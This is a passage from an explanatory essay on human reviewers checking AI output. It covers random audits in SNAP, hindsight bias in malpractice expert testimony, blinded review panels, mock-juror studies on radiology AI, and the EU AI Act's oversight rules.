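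Spreading the checks over time also gives an early warning of sudden failures. A team that checks 90 random items a day reaches 2,700 in a month. If a software update raised the AI's error rate tenfold, to 1.1%, reviewers who noticed every error would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within three days.

The US food-benefit programme already uses random checks to measure payment errors, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine their files and interview them again. States where errors make up at least 6% of benefits will soon have to pay part of the cost of those benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* uses a simulation to compare ways of finding errors before payments go out. The simulation includes the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that started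 at or above the 6% threshold.

| How reviewers choose what to check | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Only what the AI flags | 19 of 27 |
| Cases with the highest statistical risk of an error | 25 of 27 |
| AI flags first, then unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 of 27 |

Checking unflagged cases can catch errors the AI cannot detect, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Starting with the AI's flags saves money. In the typical jurisdiction where both methods reached the target, relying on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined method.

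These results depend on assumptions about reviewers that nobody has measured. The simulated reviewers take five minutes to check a flag and correct 80% of the real errors flagged. Without a flag, they take ten minutes to check each part of a case and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. That chance stays the same however rare errors are, so the simulation leaves out the low-prevalence effect. The alternative scenarios include higher success rates for these checks but not lower ones.

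Checking the riskiest unflagged cases should find more errors per hour than checking a random sample, but it cannot show how common errors are among all unflagged cases. An organisation that wants both to find errors and to estimate their rate has to reserve some reviewer time for a random sample, even though each case in it will almost certainly be fine.

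## How should a missed rare error be judged afterwards?

A fair judgment depends on whether competent people would have found the error in a similar queue without knowing it was there. The reviewer had to find it among hundreds or thousands of clean items. An expert witness, judge or auditor who examines it later already knows that something is wrong, so for them prevalence is close to 100%. Experts who know the outcome tend to find more than colleagues who don't, so their opinion is weak evidence of what a careful reviewer would have noticed.

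### Why the error looks obvious afterwards

Suppose a scan contains a faint spot that is equally common in healthy and diseased tissue. If 1% of scans show cancer, a radiologist who notices the spot should still put the chance of cancer at 1%. An expert witness who was already 90% sure that the scan shows a tumour will still be 90% sure after seeing the spot. Neither of them learned anything from it about whether cancer was present, but the expert may still conclude that the tumour was easy to see.

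The expert also has little reason to stop searching. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), a US appeal decided by the Eleventh Circuit, a woman had been diagnosed with cervical cancer after a laboratory examined five of her Pap smears. Her expert witness, Dorothy Rosenthal, knew the diagnosis and spent about 90 minutes on the slides, or about 18 minutes each if there were five. A pathologist quoted by Paxton (2015) says a slide normally takes ten minutes at most, though Rosenthal may have spent some of the 90 minutes taking photographs.

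Knowing where to look increases false alarms as well as detections. In a web-based experiment, 12 radiologists examined 40 chest images twice, two weeks apart. Half of the images showed a nodule. The second time, the experimenters told the radiologists that every patient had a lung tumour six months later, and in which lobe. They then located an average of 2.1 of the five faintest nodules, up from 0.9, but hardly any more of the obvious ones. They also marked nodules in the named lobe on an average of 7.8 of the 20 normal images, up from 4.2. An expert witness who knows the outcome can therefore report a tumour that the original image does not show.

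Hindsight may affect perception too. In *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, Schill, Gray and Brady (2023) asked 34 radiologists which of two kinds of abnormality each mammogram contained. On images almost hidden by visual noise, radiologists scored 60% if they had already seen the clear version and 55% if they hadn't. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. The difference is small. Every image was abnormal, so the experiment doesn't show that hindsight helps people detect an abnormality.

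Jurors face the same difficulty with less training. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is hard to persuade laypeople to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality that they can see themselves once someone has pointed it out.

### Experts who don't know the outcome

Jack Bierig, a lawyer who helped the College of American Pathologists write guidelines for expert witnesses, compares the usual expert review to showing a witness a single suspect and asking whether that person committed the crime. Blinded review is like a lineup, where the witness has to pick the suspect out. The expert examines the disputed image among others without knowing which one is disputed or what happened to the patient.

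Swedish researchers tested whether the mix of mammograms in a review affects how many cancers readers judge to have been missed. They used screening mammograms from 59 women who later developed symptoms of breast cancer between screenings. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) reports that readers who examined only these mammograms classed 25% to 27% of the cancers as missed at screening. When the researchers mixed the 59 with 416 other mammograms, the share fell to 12% to 15%. About 16% of the mixed set came from women with cancer, many times the rate in ordinary screening, so the share might have fallen further at a realistic prevalence.

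In *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) sent 31 radiologists a CT scan from a settled lawsuit, along with five other scans. Four expert witnesses for the patient had identified three findings that the original radiologist did not report, including a 1 mm widening of the joints between two vertebrae that was central to the case. None of the 31 radiologists reported the widening. They were evidently competent, since at least 30 of them correctly read another scan showing injuries from a car accident, according to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*.

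None of the 31 blinded radiologists noticed the widening. This is strong evidence about one scan, although it is still compatible with up to 9% of radiologists noticing it. It can't show how often expert witnesses are wrong in general. It also doesn't fully vindicate the original radiologist, because 19 of the blinded readers reported a fracture that the original radiologist had not mentioned.

Relying on a single expert is a problem even without hindsight. Renshaw, Holladay and Geils (2005), in *Results of multiple‐slide, blinded review of Papanicolaou slides*, examined a programme in which several cytotechnologists, the laboratory staff who screen Pap smears, reviewed 135 slides from lawsuits. The reviewers unanimously called about 10% of the slides abnormal and 4% normal, and disagreed about the rest. The researchers estimated that a single expert would call 56% abnormal. Requiring everyone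 to agree would lower that figure in any group, so the gap between 56% and 10% mostly reflects how much competent people differ.

A panel therefore needs a threshold. *Blinded review of Papanicolaou smears in the context of litigation* (Renshaw, Young and Holladay, 2004) proposed ten blinded reviews. If at least seven reviewers call the slide abnormal, a competent laboratory should regularly have caught it. If five or fewer do, a competent laboratory would not regularly have caught it. The binomial formula gives the chance of each result for a hard slide, which 40% of screeners would catch, and for an ordinary abnormal slide, which 80% would catch.

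| | Five or fewer of ten | Six of ten | Seven or more of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slide (40% catch it) | 83% | 11% | 5% |
| Ordinary abnormal slide (80% catch it) | 3% | 9% | 88% |

Ten reviewers are enough to make serious mistakes uncommon, but one expert, who would call the hard slide abnormal four times in ten, is not.

US courts do not have to insist on blinding. In the Adams case, the trial judge excluded Rosenthal's testimony partly because she had not done a blinded review. The appeal court reversed that decision, finding her approach reliable enough for a jury to hear and noting that the laboratory's own expert had also worked unblinded. Paxton reports that the judges described the guidelines from pathologists' organisations as policy proposals to limit how courts could find those organisations' members negligent.

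It is reasonable to suspect a profession that sets the test for its own negligence, since it has an interest in making the test hard to fail. Patrick Malone Law, a firm that represents patients, objects that only the most egregious cases could then go forward. A rule that every blinded reader must find the error would excuse a reviewer who missed something nine out of ten colleagues would catch. But this objection applies to how many readers must find the error rather than to blinding, which can also help patients. Canadian Lawyer's *When radiologists get it wrong* quotes a lawyer who points out that accusations of hindsight are weaker when the expert reached a conclusion before learning what happened.

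### What prevalence would make the test fair?

The test should have the same prevalence as the reviewer's queue, but commercial versions have a much higher prevalence. AuntMinnie's *Start-up takes aim at bias in expert witness testimony* describes a service that places the disputed scan among six to 12 others, so that scan alone makes up 8% to 14% of the set, even if all the others are normal. Robinson and Mehta (2021), in *Bias in Radiology Litigation*, write that lawyers have used such reviews in more than 130 lawsuits, and that the experts know at least one scan is in dispute. Robinson and Mehta run the company that sells the service.

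A reviewer who missed an abnormality could fail when compared with readers in a test but pass when compared with readers in the clinic. Suppose 70% of readers find the abnormality in a test where half the images are abnormal, which would just meet the pass mark of seven in ten. If their detection shifted as much as it did in the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, where misses rose from 12% in the laboratory to 30% in the clinic, only about 45% would find the same abnormality in the clinic. Prevalence may not account for all of that shift.

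Matching the prevalence takes a lot of reading. At 1%, each of the ten reviewers needs 100 items, or 1,000 in total. In the earlier example of a cleared pile with 0.11% prevalence, each needs about 890. At 100 items an hour, the panel would need roughly 89 hours in total to settle one dispute. The items would also need the same AI marks the original reviewer saw, including any wrong ones.

Hiding the disputed item in other reviewers' ordinary work would be cheaper and more realistic. In *Unbiased review of digital diagnostic images in practice*, researchers slipped seven chest X-rays with fictitious patient details into the evening workloads of six radiologists, none of whom reported noticing. However, Robinson and Mehta note that hospital security rules generally forbid storing false patient records, and that someone has to pose as the referring doctor if the radiologist calls with a question.

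A test with many abnormal items is easier to run and can still clear a reviewer of blame. If most blinded readers miss the error even when errors are common, they would hardly do better when errors are rare. The more expensive test, in which errors are as rare as in the original review, is needed only if most of them find the error.

### Mock jurors and AI

Jurors who are told what an AI found have one more piece of hindsight when they judge a radiologist's miss. In an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned the AI's error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities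 for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. An AI flag shows that the scan contained some sign of the bleed, but participants may have overestimated how much the radiologist should have inferred from it. In the earlier screening example, only one flag in 19 was correct, so dismissing a flag was nearly always right.

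The more lenient verdicts also have some logic, because targets that an AI misses are often hard for people to spot too. But every error in a pile the AI has cleared is one it missed, so this defence would apply equally to a careful reviewer and to one who approved the whole pile unread.

How the radiologist used the AI also affected blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later experiment with nearly 300 mock jurors. In the case they judged, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. 75% of jurors faulted a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the flag. They were more forgiving when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether this first reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

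*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites US experiments outside radiology that also suggest jurors are more likely to blame doctors who reject an AI's recommendation. If doctors expect this, their safest course is to agree with the AI, which removes much of the reason for having a person check it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

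Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output. It does not make a reviewer who over-relies on a system negligent, and it sets no acceptable miss rate.

The requirement does not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates that regulation to 24 July 2026. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

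Awareness is a modest goal. In the experiments with marked mammograms, a mild warning that the marks could be wrong had no effect. A provider could display such a warning on every screen without making reviewers much less likely to miss an error. The article would help reviewers more if regulators asked providers for evidence that people using the system still catch its mistakes.

### The reviewer or the queue?

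One view is that a professional who signs something must find any error in it, because other people rely on the signature and reviewers have less reason to check if a miss has no consequences for them. Incentives can help, but extra points for finding rare targets reduced the low-prevalence effect without removing it, and punishing only misses encourages people to flag almost everything.

Irish courts have considered a demanding version of this duty. Ruth Morrissey, who was diagnosed with cervical cancer in 2014, sued over two smear tests taken in 2009 and 2012. The High Court held that screeners should have "absolute confidence" in a sample before reporting it as negative, according to The Irish Times' *HSE and labs lose appeal over standard of care*. In signal detection terms, that standard requires a very loose criterion. Health officials feared that every miss would count as negligence.

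In 2020 the Supreme Court rejected that reading. According to The Irish Times' *‘Doomsday predictions’ over court approach to cervical case dismissed*, the Chief Justice pointed out that the High Court had not found the laboratory negligent for failing to spot suspicious material on the 2012 slide, because competent screeners could have disagreed about it. The High Court did find the laboratory negligent over whether the sample was adequate to test. Medical Independent (2020) describes the national health service, which ran the screening programme, as "primarily liable". A screener can therefore have a strict duty while the organisation that runs the programme is also liable.

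The opposing view is that the organisation that designed the queue is responsible for errors caused by a predictable human limit, because it decides which cases people read, how fast they must work and what the AI shows them. For example, Marshall Austin, a pathologist interviewed by Paxton, says that some commercial laboratories once pushed staff to examine far too many Pap smear slides, and that it was easy to find errors a lighter workload might have prevented.

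A group's predictable miss rate does not excuse every reviewer in it. Suppose reviewers in the same queue typically miss 30% of planted errors and one of them misses 60%. The queue can account for only about half of that person's misses. Planted errors can reveal such a difference over time, but they can't show whether the queue accounts for a particular miss. Blinded tests of the disputed item can help determine that.

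| Most blinded readers find it when errors are common | Most find it at the queue's own prevalence | Where the evidence points |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The error was too hard for most competent reviewers |
| Yes | No | The design of the queue |
| Yes | Yes | The reviewer, or conditions that day, such as a rushed shift |

In the second case, the designer is not automatically at fault either. Blaming the designer would still require evidence that a reasonable change, such as a slower pace or a different set of cases to review, would have led more people to find the error. If the only alternative was reviewing without AI and missing more errors overall, the design may have been right despite this miss.

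Records of how the reviewer worked are useful but easy to misread. Lawyers have presented logs of reading times as evidence of carelessness. A very short time can be such evidence, since nobody can read a ten-page report in two seconds, so radiologists quoted in Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers* go too far when they reply that time per image is a personal trait with no bearing on the quality of care. But experts spend less time on each image when they expect few abnormalities, so a fairly quick reading may only show that the reviewer had adapted to the queue. A fair comparison is with colleagues' times in the same queue.

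The case for personal responsibility is stronger for many AI drafts than for scans. An abnormality on a scan can be faint or ambiguous, but almost anyone who compares a letter with the patient's record will find a wrong dose. Judging the miss then depends on whether the reviewer opened the record, which software can log, and whether they had time to do so. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, a reviewer can complete 40 in an eight-hour day. An employer who expects 100 allows less than five minutes for each and can hardly claim that every signed draft was fully checked.
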